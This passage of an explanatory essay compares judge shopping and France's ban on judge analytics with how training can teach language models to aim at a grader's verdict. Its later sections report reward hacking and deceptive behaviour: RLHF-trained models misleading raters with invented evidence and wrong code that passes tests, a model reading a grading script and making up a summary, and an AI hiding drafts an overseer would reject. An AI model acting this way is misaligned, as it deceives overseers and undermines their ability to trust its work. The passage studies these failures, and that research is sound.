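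Efforts to adopt a binding rule have made little progress. Shanor and the Brennan Center proposed one in *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule* (2023). More than two years later, the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025) still described the matter as "under active review". In July 2026, Republican Senator Eric Schmitt introduced a bill to require random assignment in trial and appeals courts. He named it after a judge he considers biased, according to his office's *Senator Schmitt Introduces the BOASBERG Act to Block Judicial Shopping* (2026). Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* reported that court observers doubted it would make much difference. In September 2026, the Northern District of Texas was still assigning cases by division.

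Even a binding rule would leave plaintiffs free to choose the district. Senator John Cornyn's office complained that left-wing plaintiffs would still be sure of a left-wing judge in the districts they prefer. The Brennan Center concedes that liberals look for friendly districts too, but it sees a big difference between choosing a pool of judges and choosing a judge. It compares the first to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random pool, and the second to a prosecutor putting jurors on the panel. The size of the difference depends on the pool. If ten of a district's twelve judges lean the plaintiff's way, random assignment still gives the plaintiff an 83 percent chance of getting one of them.

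### Withdrawing after the draw

Assigning judges by lottery also fails if a plaintiff can draw again. Early in a federal case, a plaintiff can withdraw the suit without the court's permission and then file a new one. A plaintiff could repeat this until they drew a judge they favoured.

Courts treat withdrawing a lawsuit to avoid a judge as misconduct, but they have to show that this was the reason for withdrawing. The best-documented recent inquiry is *In re Vague*, which concerned two lawsuits against an Alabama law that banned certain medical treatments for transgender minors. The three-judge panel's *Final Report of Inquiry* (Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock, 2023) reconstructs what the plaintiffs' lawyers did over eight days in April 2022.

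One team of lawyers sued in the Northern District of Alabama on 8 April. Another sued in the Middle District three days later and tried to have its case assigned to Judge Myron Thompson, who had ruled for transgender plaintiffs in a case about driver's licences. The second team marked its suit as related to that case, which Thompson had closed over a year earlier, and telephoned his chambers. The draw assigned the suit to a different judge, who transferred it to the Northern District, where a new draw assigned it to Judge Liles Burke.

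On the afternoon of 15 April, the judge in the first suit, who was busy with a long criminal trial, passed it to Burke as well. Less than two hours later, both teams withdrew their suits, nine minutes apart. Some of the lawyers then brought a new case in the Middle District.

The panel took sworn testimony from all 39 lawyers and concluded "without reservation" that some had tried to get around random assignment. In February 2025, almost three years after the withdrawals, Burke publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers and referred them for further discipline, as Bloomberg Law's *Transgender Care Case Lawyers Punished for 'Judge-Shopping'* (2025) reported. Enforcing random assignment this way is slow and depends on being able to question people about their motives.

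The lawyers had risked their careers to avoid Burke, but their forecast of how he would rule was also wrong. The new case ended up with him anyway, and he gave them much of what they wanted by blocking the ban on puberty blockers, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers representing transgender plaintiffs face possible sanctions for alleged 'judge shopping'*. An appeals court later lifted his order.

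### Is choosing a judge just good lawyering?

The three lawyers appealed. Seven law professors supported them, arguing that federal law does not forbid what they did and that the sanctions could frighten off lawyers who take cases for free, according to Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*. The appeal was still pending in January 2026, when two of the lawyers accused the judges of trying to "rewrite" the federal rules, Law360 reported.

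This defence has some merit. The rules give plaintiffs a choice of court and, early on, a right to withdraw. Clients expect their lawyers to use every lawful advantage, and a lawyer who ignored what everyone knew about a judge would be serving them badly. On this view, whoever wrote the assignment rules is at fault. That seems right about Texas's filings in Victoria, which broke no rule, but it is harder to blame the rules when lawyers marked a case as related to one that had long been closed.

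Another defence is that plaintiffs may choose a judge for being good at the job. Albright's admirers credit him with expertise and efficient procedures. One Waco lawyer praised him in IPWatchdog's *As Judge Albright Prepares to Leave the Bench* (2026) for working effectively with all parties. Random assignment can move cases from an expert to a judge with little patent experience. Two of the first patent cases filed after the 2022 order went to Judge Alia Moses, who had not had a patent case in nearly 20 years on the bench, according to the Southeast Texas Record.

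But if a judge were attractive only for being competent, defendants with good cases should want that judge too. The American Bar Association's resolution uses this idea. In suits over state or federal laws and regulations, it would let the predictable judge keep the case unless a party objects, in which case the clerk would draw a judge from the whole district. A defendant may object for bad reasons, such as hoping for a more lenient judge. A court could also keep the expertise and prevent judge shopping by drawing from several judges who all know patent law, though this would go against the Judicial Conference's wish for judges to remain generalists.

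### The disputes that judges never see

Once both sides can predict a verdict, they may have no reason to go to court at all. The earlier $1 million claim, with a 25 percent chance of success, was worth $50,000 to the plaintiff after $200,000 in costs. If the defendant has the same costs and makes the same forecast, going to court costs the defendant $450,000 on average. Any settlement between those two sums leaves both better off. In this simple model they go to court only if

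(plaintiff's estimate of the chance − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > total legal costs.

Here the plaintiff would have to be more than 40 percentage points more optimistic than the defendant.

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein used this reasoning to predict which cases reach a verdict. When the evidence is overwhelming, both sides expect the same outcome and settle. In a close case, small differences in how the two sides read it can lead to very different estimates of the odds. The cases that reach a verdict should therefore cluster near the line between winning and losing, and plaintiffs should win about half of them, wherever the law draws that line.

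If that is right, a win rate can hide a judge's bias. Suppose a judge becomes more generous to plaintiffs and everyone knows it. Defendants will settle claims that they used to fight, weaker claims will take their place in court, and plaintiffs will still win about half the time. But plaintiffs won only about 25 percent of the district court cases that Mahari and Lera studied, and the rate varied between judges. Priest and Klein's result holds only if both sides forecast well and have about the same amount at stake. Even so, differences in win rates may understate how much judges differ.

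The theory is about the chances the parties saw beforehand, which researchers usually can't observe. A 50 percent win rate could come from a hundred toss-ups, or from fifty certain winners and fifty certain losers. Stiglitz therefore tested the theory with the forecasting model's probabilities for the Supreme Court's 2024 term. Most cases had a predicted chance of reversal somewhat above 50 percent, with an average of 65 percent, and either side looked certain to lose in very few. Stiglitz reads this as broad support for Priest and Klein, and says the probabilities tilt towards reversal because the justices tend to take cases where they want to overturn the lower court's decision.

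The support is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who knew only how often the Court reverses would give every case the same middling probability and would also find no certain losers. Stiglitz's model uses more information than that, but it tends to default to reversal, so some of the apparent uncertainty may come from the model rather than the cases. The full model also uses the oral argument, which happens long after most chances to settle. And the justices pick their own cases, so parties' decisions to settle only partly explain which cases the Court hears.

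Decided cases are a biased sample of disputes. Suppose that out of 1,000 disputes, 900 have an obvious outcome and 100 are toss-ups. If the parties settle all the obvious ones, the court decides only the toss-ups, and a good forecaster gets about 50 of them right. The court looks unpredictable, although the same forecaster could have correctly predicted about 950 of the original 1,000.

A judge's leanings can also affect a dispute in which the judge never issues a ruling that others could check. When Donald Trump sued CBS in Amarillo in 2024 over its editing of an interview, many observers thought the suit was frivolous. CBS still signalled that it would offer a large settlement, and the Brennan Center suggests that predictions about how Judge Kacsmaryk would rule may have been part of the reason.

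The bias would be different for an AI system that decides which of its drafts to submit. In a lawsuit either side can offer to settle, so likely wins and likely losses both drop out. An AI system has no opponent, so it would hold back only the drafts it expected the overseer to reject. The overseer would then see mostly work it was already inclined to approve, and a high approval rate would be weak evidence about the system's work as a whole. Stiglitz suggests checking for selection in the courts by making the same forecasts for cases that stopped at the appeals courts and comparing them with the forecasts for cases that went on. A developer could make a similar comparison by keeping the discarded drafts and having someone grade a random sample of them.

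## Why did France ban judge analytics, and did it work?

US courts have tried to stop judge shopping by changing how they assign cases. In 2019 France took another approach and made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions. The law targeted judge analytics, the use of statistics or models for this purpose.

### The asylum statistics

France's Digital Republic Act of October 2016 required courts to publish their decisions free online. In the same year Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning specialist, published a judge-by-judge analysis of French asylum decisions. Some judges had rejected almost every request, while others had rejected very few, as the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen recount in Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019).

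The sample was large and judges got their cases at random, so Langford and Madsen find the evidence of bias compelling. The figures suggest that an applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the case, but we can't tell from them whether the strict judges, the lenient ones or both were getting the law wrong.

Benesty also created a non-profit website, Supra Legem, where anyone could follow these differences and look for similar ones in other kinds of cases. Judges had made no comment when he sent them the analysis in advance, but they reacted quickly to the website. Lower-court judges sent him a large number of emails, and the administrative judges' union published several critical articles. Much of the press took the judges' side and compared the site to Uber.

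In 2017 a government-appointed commission on open data, chaired by the law professor Loïc Cadiet, recommended changing the law. In Parliament, Forteza and Belhamiti then proposed banning all reuse of judges' names in *Amendement n° CL721*, though they noted that no European country removed the names from decisions. After their amendment lapsed, Forteza and the other deputies of the governing party proposed a narrower rule, which the National Assembly adopted. It kept judges' names on published decisions but restricted how people could use them.

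### What Article 33 forbids

The ban is in Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019 (Journal officiel, *LOI no 2019-222 du 23 mars 2019 de programmation 2018-2022*, 2019). It prohibits anyone from reusing the identity data of court clerks and *magistrats*, who include prosecutors as well as judges, with the "purpose or effect" of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The word "effect" makes the rule broad, because a researcher could break it without meaning to rank anyone.

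Article 33 relies on the penal code for its prison sentence. Under Article 226-18 of the code, unfairly collecting personal data carries up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Two other articles of the code add penalties, and sanctions under data-protection law can also apply.

Under the ban, anyone can still read a decision and see who made it. They can also predict a case's outcome from its facts and the law, or compare courts, as long as they don't use judges' identities. It is less clear whether a law professor may write an article criticising one judge's line of rulings, since that would be analysing the judge's practices.

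### The official reasons

In *Amendement n° 1425*, Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) explained that they wanted to prevent the profiling and ranking of judges. Their two examples were claims that one judge is harsher than another and that a judge sides with women more often than with men. They did not mention litigants choosing their court.

Preventing forum shopping is one of the official grounds for the ban, though only in the account of Parliament's intentions given by the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws before they take effect. A group of deputies had argued that the ban violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial, because better knowledge of how judges decide would make litigants more equal. The Conseil rejected their challenge in decision 2019-778 DC. According to paragraph 93, Parliament wanted to stop people from using published decisions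 to build profiles of judges and clerks, since such profiles could lead to "pressions" (pressure) or "stratégies de choix de juridiction" (strategies for choosing a court).

The Conseil answered the equality argument in one sentence, saying that the ban creates no unjustified distinction between litigants and does not upset the balance between the parties to a case. The deputies had raised free expression only against a different part of Article 33, which lets clerks black out parts of decisions or refuse copies. The Conseil found that the ban breached no other constitutional requirement, but gave no reasoning about free expression.

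### Objections and replies

Langford and Madsen are mainly concerned about free expression, and they compare the ban to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression only if the restriction has a legitimate aim, is set out in a clear law, and is necessary in a democratic society. Langford and Madsen accept that France could argue it has a legitimate aim. The European Court of Human Rights has said that states may protect judges from destructive attacks that are essentially unfounded.

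Langford and Madsen think the ban goes much too far. It makes no exception for non-commercial research, and they find no safeguards in it against abuse. It also seems to cover traditional scholarship. American lawyers use the term "Warren Court" to link a set of legal doctrines to Chief Justice Earl Warren, and a French professor who did the same for a French judge might be committing an offence. Langford and Madsen even ask whether the police could arrest them in France for their research on French judges in international courts. That worry is probably overdone, because the Conseil described the ban as applying to names in decisions that courts publish electronically under the French open-data rules.

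They also object that the ban hides real disparities, and they suspect that its supporters were more worried about bias being exposed than about needless attacks on judges. A reader commenting on their article pointed out that a party who believes a judge is biased can ask for a different one, but that it is hard to see how anyone could argue for this without analysing the judge's behaviour.

The law's defenders can reply that French courts traditionally issue rulings as institutions and don't publish dissenting opinions. If three judges decide a case together, a statistic under one judge's name may count decisions that she voted against. This is a good reason to be careful with such statistics, but it doesn't apply to judges who sit alone.

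French judges also argued that publishing their individual figures put pressure on them to move towards the average. A judge who knows a website is ranking her may start to think about her rejection rate instead of the case in front of her. The strength of this argument depends on why judges' rates differ. If one judge gets weaker cases, moving towards the average would make her decisions worse. But if judges treat similar cases differently, equal treatment requires their rates to move somewhat closer together.

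Defenders could add that researchers can study disparities without naming the judges. Zambrano did roughly this in the study of French custody rulings, using pseudonyms for the judges to comply with French privacy law. But a researcher has to sort rulings by judge before replacing the names, and that arguably counts as reusing identity data for analysis. The defence would be more convincing if the law clearly allowed such work.

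### What happened after 2019

There seems to be no public record of anyone being prosecuted under the ban. This could mean that people obey it, or that prosecutors don't look for violations. The threat of five years in prison can also discourage researchers and companies even if no one is tried.

After the ban, legal-technology companies such as Predictice continued to sell forecasts of how a type of case would turn out and how much compensation a court might award. They can make these forecasts without profiling named judges.

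No published study appears to have measured whether the ban reduced forum shopping. Such a study would be difficult, partly because there is no good period to compare with. French courts only began to publish their decisions in bulk in 2021, so the ban was already in force when large-scale judge analytics would have become practical. The ban also prohibits comparing named judges, which is how a researcher would use published decisions to find out which judges are generous to plaintiffs and whether plaintiffs seek them out.

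The claim that the ban worked therefore rests on there being no public market in judge rankings. This is some evidence that the ban stopped people from publishing rankings, but it isn't evidence that litigants stopped choosing their courts.

### The attempt to remove the names

Many judges did not think that the ban gave them enough protection. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest judges' union, objected to the open-data plan in November 2018, calling it incompatible with judges' independence and dangerous to the privacy and safety of everyone named in a decision. By May 2025, the union was warning of growing risks to court staff. During debates on a bill against drug trafficking, it had asked Parliament to remove the names of judges and clerks. In February 2025, the justice minister had asked whether the 2019 rules were still suitable.

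A ban on analytics doesn't protect judges from threats, because a drug trafficker who wants to threaten a judge needs her name, not her conviction rate. The union's demand therefore makes sense even if the ban has stopped every kind of profiling.

The government took up the idea in a criminal justice bill, Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes*, which it submitted to the Senate in March 2026. Article 10 would have removed the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from decisions that courts put online and from copies they give to people not involved in the case. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale describes the purpose as preventing anyone from profiling court staff with generative AI.

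The 2019 ban already made that kind of profiling illegal, so the proposal suggests that the government did not expect the ban to be enough. In 2016, Benesty needed technical skill and a large collection of decisions to compare judges. Ten years later, a lawyer can give a chatbot a few dozen of a judge's rulings and ask which arguments tend to persuade her, and prosecutors are unlikely to find out.

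The Senate passed the bill on 14 April but removed lawyers from Article 10, because some lawyers had objected and senators thought their situation differed from that of judges and clerks. The profession's representatives then told the Assembly that they did not want to be the only ones left out, and some deputies proposed putting lawyers back in.

Other deputies wanted to delete the whole article. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, argued that removing names would make decisions harder to understand and weaken the analysis of case law. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, appealed to transparency and to citizens', researchers' and journalists' access to court decisions. The Assembly adopted both amendments, along with amendments to Article 10 from the left-wing La France insoumise (Coulomme, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026, *Amendement n° 340*) and the far-right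 National Rally (Josserand, Allisio and colleagues, 2026, *Amendement n° 387*).

A joint committee of deputies and senators met on 8 July to settle the differences between the two versions of the bill. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien, 2026) records that Bergantz, who spoke for the Assembly, regretted that Article 10 had not found a majority there. She pointed out that several inquiries, including one by the Senate, had supported anonymising decisions. The Senate's negotiators agreed with her on the substance but accepted the article's deletion to get a deal.

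The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026), has nothing on anonymising judges, and its Article 10 is about pre-trial detention. The Conseil constitutionnel approved most of the text on 23 July, according to LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026). The bill became law no. 2026-651 that day, according to the Direction des affaires criminelles et des grâces' *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651* (2026). Judges' names therefore stay on published decisions, and the 2019 ban on analysing judges still applies.

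### Who can still predict a French judge?

The ban makes judges less predictable to people who rely on published analysis, but it does nothing to stop judges from departing from the law. A judge who rejected nearly every asylum request in 2016 could keep doing so, with less risk that anyone would point it out.

The ban should affect gaming most when litigants try to choose their evaluator, since the Conseil had strategic choices of court in mind. But these litigants choose between courts, and statistics about courts are still legal. If plaintiffs win far more often in one city than in another, a company can publish the figures, and plaintiffs can file there if the rules allow it. Forecasts about individual judges would add little where a court assigns cases at random.

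The ban matters more where one judge hears all the cases of a certain kind, as in Texas's single-judge divisions. Comparing two such courts amounts to comparing two judges, so the ban may well cover it.

Tailoring the submission is much harder to prevent. Once a lawyer knows which judge will hear the case, she can read that judge's earlier decisions and lead with the kind of argument that worked before. Lawyers regard this as ordinary preparation. The law, read literally, might forbid it as analysis of the judge's practices, but nobody could enforce that ban against a lawyer reading in her office.

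A litigant choosing what to submit mostly needs to know how often a judge decides each way, to work out whether to settle, drop the claim or appeal. Published statistics would help, though litigants who often go to court can do without them.

Suppose an insurance company fights 400 claims a year in a court where ten judges share the cases equally. In two years, it sees 80 rulings by each judge. Nine of the judges find for the claimant 25 percent of the time, and the tenth does so 35 percent of the time. Over 80 cases, luck typically moves a judge's rate by about five points, so the generous judge will usually stand out. The insurer will sometimes be wrong, because about a quarter of the time at least one of the nine ordinary judges will reach 35 percent by luck. But it can still use the rates to settle more of the claims that go to the tenth judge and fight more of the others.

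Someone who brings a single case against the insurer sees only one ruling. She could hire a good lawyer who knows the local judges, but that costs money, and the insurer can hire one too. A public website would have shown both sides the same figures.

The insurer's records may also be legal, though other data-protection rules might still apply. The Conseil described the ban as covering names in decisions that courts publish electronically, and the insurer received its rulings as a party to the cases. Even if the insurer broke the law, a spreadsheet on a company's own computers is much harder to discover than a website.

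This is why the deputies' argument about equality deserved a fuller answer. The ban applies the same rule to every litigant, but it takes away information that one-time litigants need more than frequent ones do. In the ban's defence, large litigants had the advantage of private experience long before 2019. They might have gained more than one-time litigants from public statistics, since they have more cases to settle and more choice about where to fight them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but it is hard to see how the ban could reduce the advantage that large litigants already had.

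An AI model in training is more like the insurer than the one-time claimant, because it can learn a grader's habits from its own scores without any published analysis.

Removing judges' names from published decisions would have made it harder for outsiders to profile judges, including with a chatbot. Researchers would also have lost the names. But Article 10 covered online decisions and copies for third parties, and the insurer would still have known who decided its own cases. Experienced lawyers might also have guessed many of the missing names from the court and the date.

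## How can training teach a model to aim at the verdict?

Every score in training changes a language model a little. If the overseer has a blind spot, these changes can add up to behaviour that exploits it. The model doesn't need to keep records and compare rates, as the insurance company did to find its generous judge.

### From a score to a change in the model

Developers use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a program comes to repeat whatever scored well, to train language models on graded work. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less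 likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a tax question: one correct and detailed, one correct and brief, one wrong and detailed, and one wrong and brief. A hurried grader takes detail as a sign of care and passes only the two detailed answers. Training then reinforces both detailed answers equally and discourages both brief ones equally, so the model becomes more detailed but no more accurate.

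Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and how a reward model trained on such ratings scores it. Training usually relies on the reward model's score, which can inherit the raters' mistakes and add new ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people treat fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy, and that experienced programmers assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

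Suppose a grader marks 1,000 yes-or-no answers and regularly gets 50 of them wrong. A model that always gives the true answer scores 950, while one that always gives the answer the grader expects scores 1,000. If the grader made no mistakes, both would score 1,000. The second model therefore never scores worse than the first, and it scores better whenever the grader is wrong. Training can still produce a truthful model if the truth is easier to learn than the grader's mistakes.

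### Saying what is true or what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose footage people would approve of. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the footage would still look fine.

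To predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to use the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training could produce a direct translator, which finds what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into words, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. If someone has stolen the diamond and faked the footage, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator answers that the diamond is still in the room.

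The developers can only grade answers they can check. In those cases, the truth matches what a careful person would conclude, so the translator, which reports the truth, and the simulator, which reports the person's conclusion, both get full marks. Adding more cases of this kind doesn't favor either one. If the graders sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it copies the mistakes.

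A partial remedy is to train on cases that would fool an observer but whose answer the developers know. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then record what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would fail on these cases, but one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent would pass. That reporter would still miss a trick that only the AI could think of.

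Developers could also favour reporters that use less computation, since looking up one fact seems easier than simulating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues reply that the AI's picture of the world might be so large and unfamiliar that translating it takes more work than simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a suggestion to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could get around this by choosing at random among the stories that fit the footage.

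These objections are deliberately demanding, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible AI for which it would fail, however unlikely that AI is. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general version of the problem, showing that no training method whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce a simulator in practice.

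Methods that look inside the model may also help. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. It also trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, on examples without "Bob". When "Bob" did appear, the probes could often still recover the correct answer from the model's middle layers. This is encouraging, but a probe can only find the truth if the model represents it. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on programs written by a model that had learned to mislead raters, and it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the model did not represent that its programs were wrong.

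*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using a model's ability to predict graders. During training, developers vary the quality of the oversight and tell the model how good it is. When people later use the model, they ask it to respond as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The developers hope the model has learned how verdicts change as oversight improves, and can extend that pattern to an overseer better than any used in training. But nobody can grade its answers at the ideal level, so the model might extend the pattern in the wrong direction.

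### How much pressure can a reward model take?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimises a model too hard against an imperfect score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

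They did this partly with reinforcement learning and partly with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is submitted. Best-of-n only selects what is submitted and never changes the model itself. To measure how far each method moved the outputs, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after optimisation. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 when n is 60,000.

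The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

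The gold score eventually fell, probably because the proxy had systematic errors that only mattered once optimisation reached unusual answers. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot be the whole explanation. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would partly select for lucky noise, but the gold score would still rise. It would rise half as fast as the proxy score if the noise varied as much as the gold score.

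Larger proxy reward models and more preference data raised the peak gold score. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more, although the comparison covered only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and gave no better gold score at a given distance from that starting behaviour.

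Later work has shown that over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimisation. Length is a known weakness of reward models. In *A Long Way To Go* (2023), reward correlated strongly with length, and training consistently made outputs longer.

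*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In its model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation adds no true gain and risks exploiting errors in the proxy reward. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a large gold model.

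Extra data is therefore an inefficient remedy. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Developers can also combine several reward models in an ensemble so that their errors partly cancel, which is similar to using a panel of judges.

### Convincing people without being right

These experiments took their gold score from another model, so they couldn't show whether optimisation fools people. Wen and colleagues tested this with human raters. They trained models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, then gave raters three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

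After training, raters approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by about 24 points, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30 to 48 percent.

The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests. After training, it wrote wrong programs that also passed tests that raters wrote themselves. In one example, its program passed 27 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 percent for the earlier model's program, but it passed all of the rater's tests. Its code was also harder to read, which made raters more dependent on testing. When Wen and colleagues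 trained models on correctness itself, the models were correct more often and misled raters far less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the story experiments. The reward model was never given the story, and the language model was given such a short extract that it couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. Neither had the information needed to tell what was true, so training could reward little besides a persuasive style.

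Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy increased from 49 to 72 percent, and the proxy score no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the human study or the programming experiment, where shortened problems and a tight limit on output may also have affected the results.

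Their criticism largely undermines the story experiments as evidence about normal training. It also suggests that giving even an imperfect grader the facts can make honest work the easier way to score well. The programming results are stronger evidence, since the model exploited a real habit of the raters.

### The legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show what can happen when legal work is graded only on its surface features. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They instructed it to read a scenario, answer the question and finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward did not depend on the answer. It was a weighted sum of three features: the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length (0.3). Each feature was measured in standard deviations from the untrained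 model's average, up to a maximum of three.

The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, the results changed as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
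| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The model got fewer questions right because it mostly stopped giving answers. It may have kept whatever legal ability it had, but the 65.7 percent accuracy comes from only about 35 answers. In a smaller test, it answered five questions and got one right.

Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never committing to an answer is the best strategy under such a reward. The proof assumes that a model can write equally long, lawyerly text with or without an answer. If so, a long essay that ends in "Yes" scores the same as that essay without the "Yes". The reward gives the model no reason to answer, but it penalises answering only if answers come with shorter or plainer text.

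The experiment also put a stronger pressure on the model, because the reward kept increasing with length well beyond the limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) per response. By the end of training, responses used all 256 tokens, so the limit may have cut off the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or just reached the limit. They tested one model in a single training run. A retest with a higher limit would help settle the question.

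The proposed repairs address the reward's defects. Developers could penalise a missing answer, ask for the answer first, or stop rewarding length before a response reaches the limit. They could also reward correctness, but a correct answer would have to earn more than about two points for a short response to match the scores of longer ones. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the existing features, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0.

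Citations need to be checked against a database of real cases. Sahoo and Shenk's automatic check for plausible citations accepted all 12 case names it found in one set of the trained model's responses, but for case names it only required each party's name to have at least three letters. They also designed a score to detect text that merely looked lawyerly. That score depended mostly on length, so it rose close to its maximum along with the reward and was no longer useful.

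### Habits that pass and models that predict their grader

The legal model's long responses with citations scored well, so training made them more common. This didn't require the model to know anything about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model "reward-seeking" only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

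A model that has learned a habit and a model that predicts its grader can look identical until their beliefs about the grader change. Suppose a model that writes long answers comes to believe that its grader now prefers short ones. If it is predicting the grader, it will switch to short answers straight away, whereas if it has only learned a habit, it will keep writing long ones until further training changes the habit. Højmark and colleagues use this kind of difference to measure reward-seeking.

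Developers can usually correct a bad habit by training the model on cases where the habit conflicts with the real aim, and rewarding the aim. Suppose a model invents citations, and the developers start checking them on tax questions. With luck, it will stop inventing citations in general. But a model that predicts its grader may learn only that someone checks citations on tax questions. It will score well in the new training, so the developers can't tell from the scores that it would still invent citations elsewhere.

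Spot checks also work better against habits, which should show up in any reasonable sample of the model's work. A model that predicts its grader can behave well whenever it expects a check, so developers need checks that it can't anticipate, or evidence from inside the model. To test such methods, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it does so.

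Ordinary training can also increase gaming without anyone intending it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models, each with one version from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. The rate at which models did something unintended that would score well was 32 to 170 percent higher after training.

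In one of their tests, a customer service model was supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers checked whether it left out the link more often for angry customers, which would be another way of selecting what reaches the evaluator. A model could do this out of habit or because it expects a bad rating, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone. The reason is clearer in another case, where Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was asked to summarise several articles and found that one file was empty. It read the grading program, saw that only the format mattered, and made up a summary.

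Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary conversation a single model might rely on habits that please users, but reason about its grader in long tasks that resemble its training. Developers may therefore need different remedies for different uses of the same model.

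## Do current models act on what they think the grader wants?

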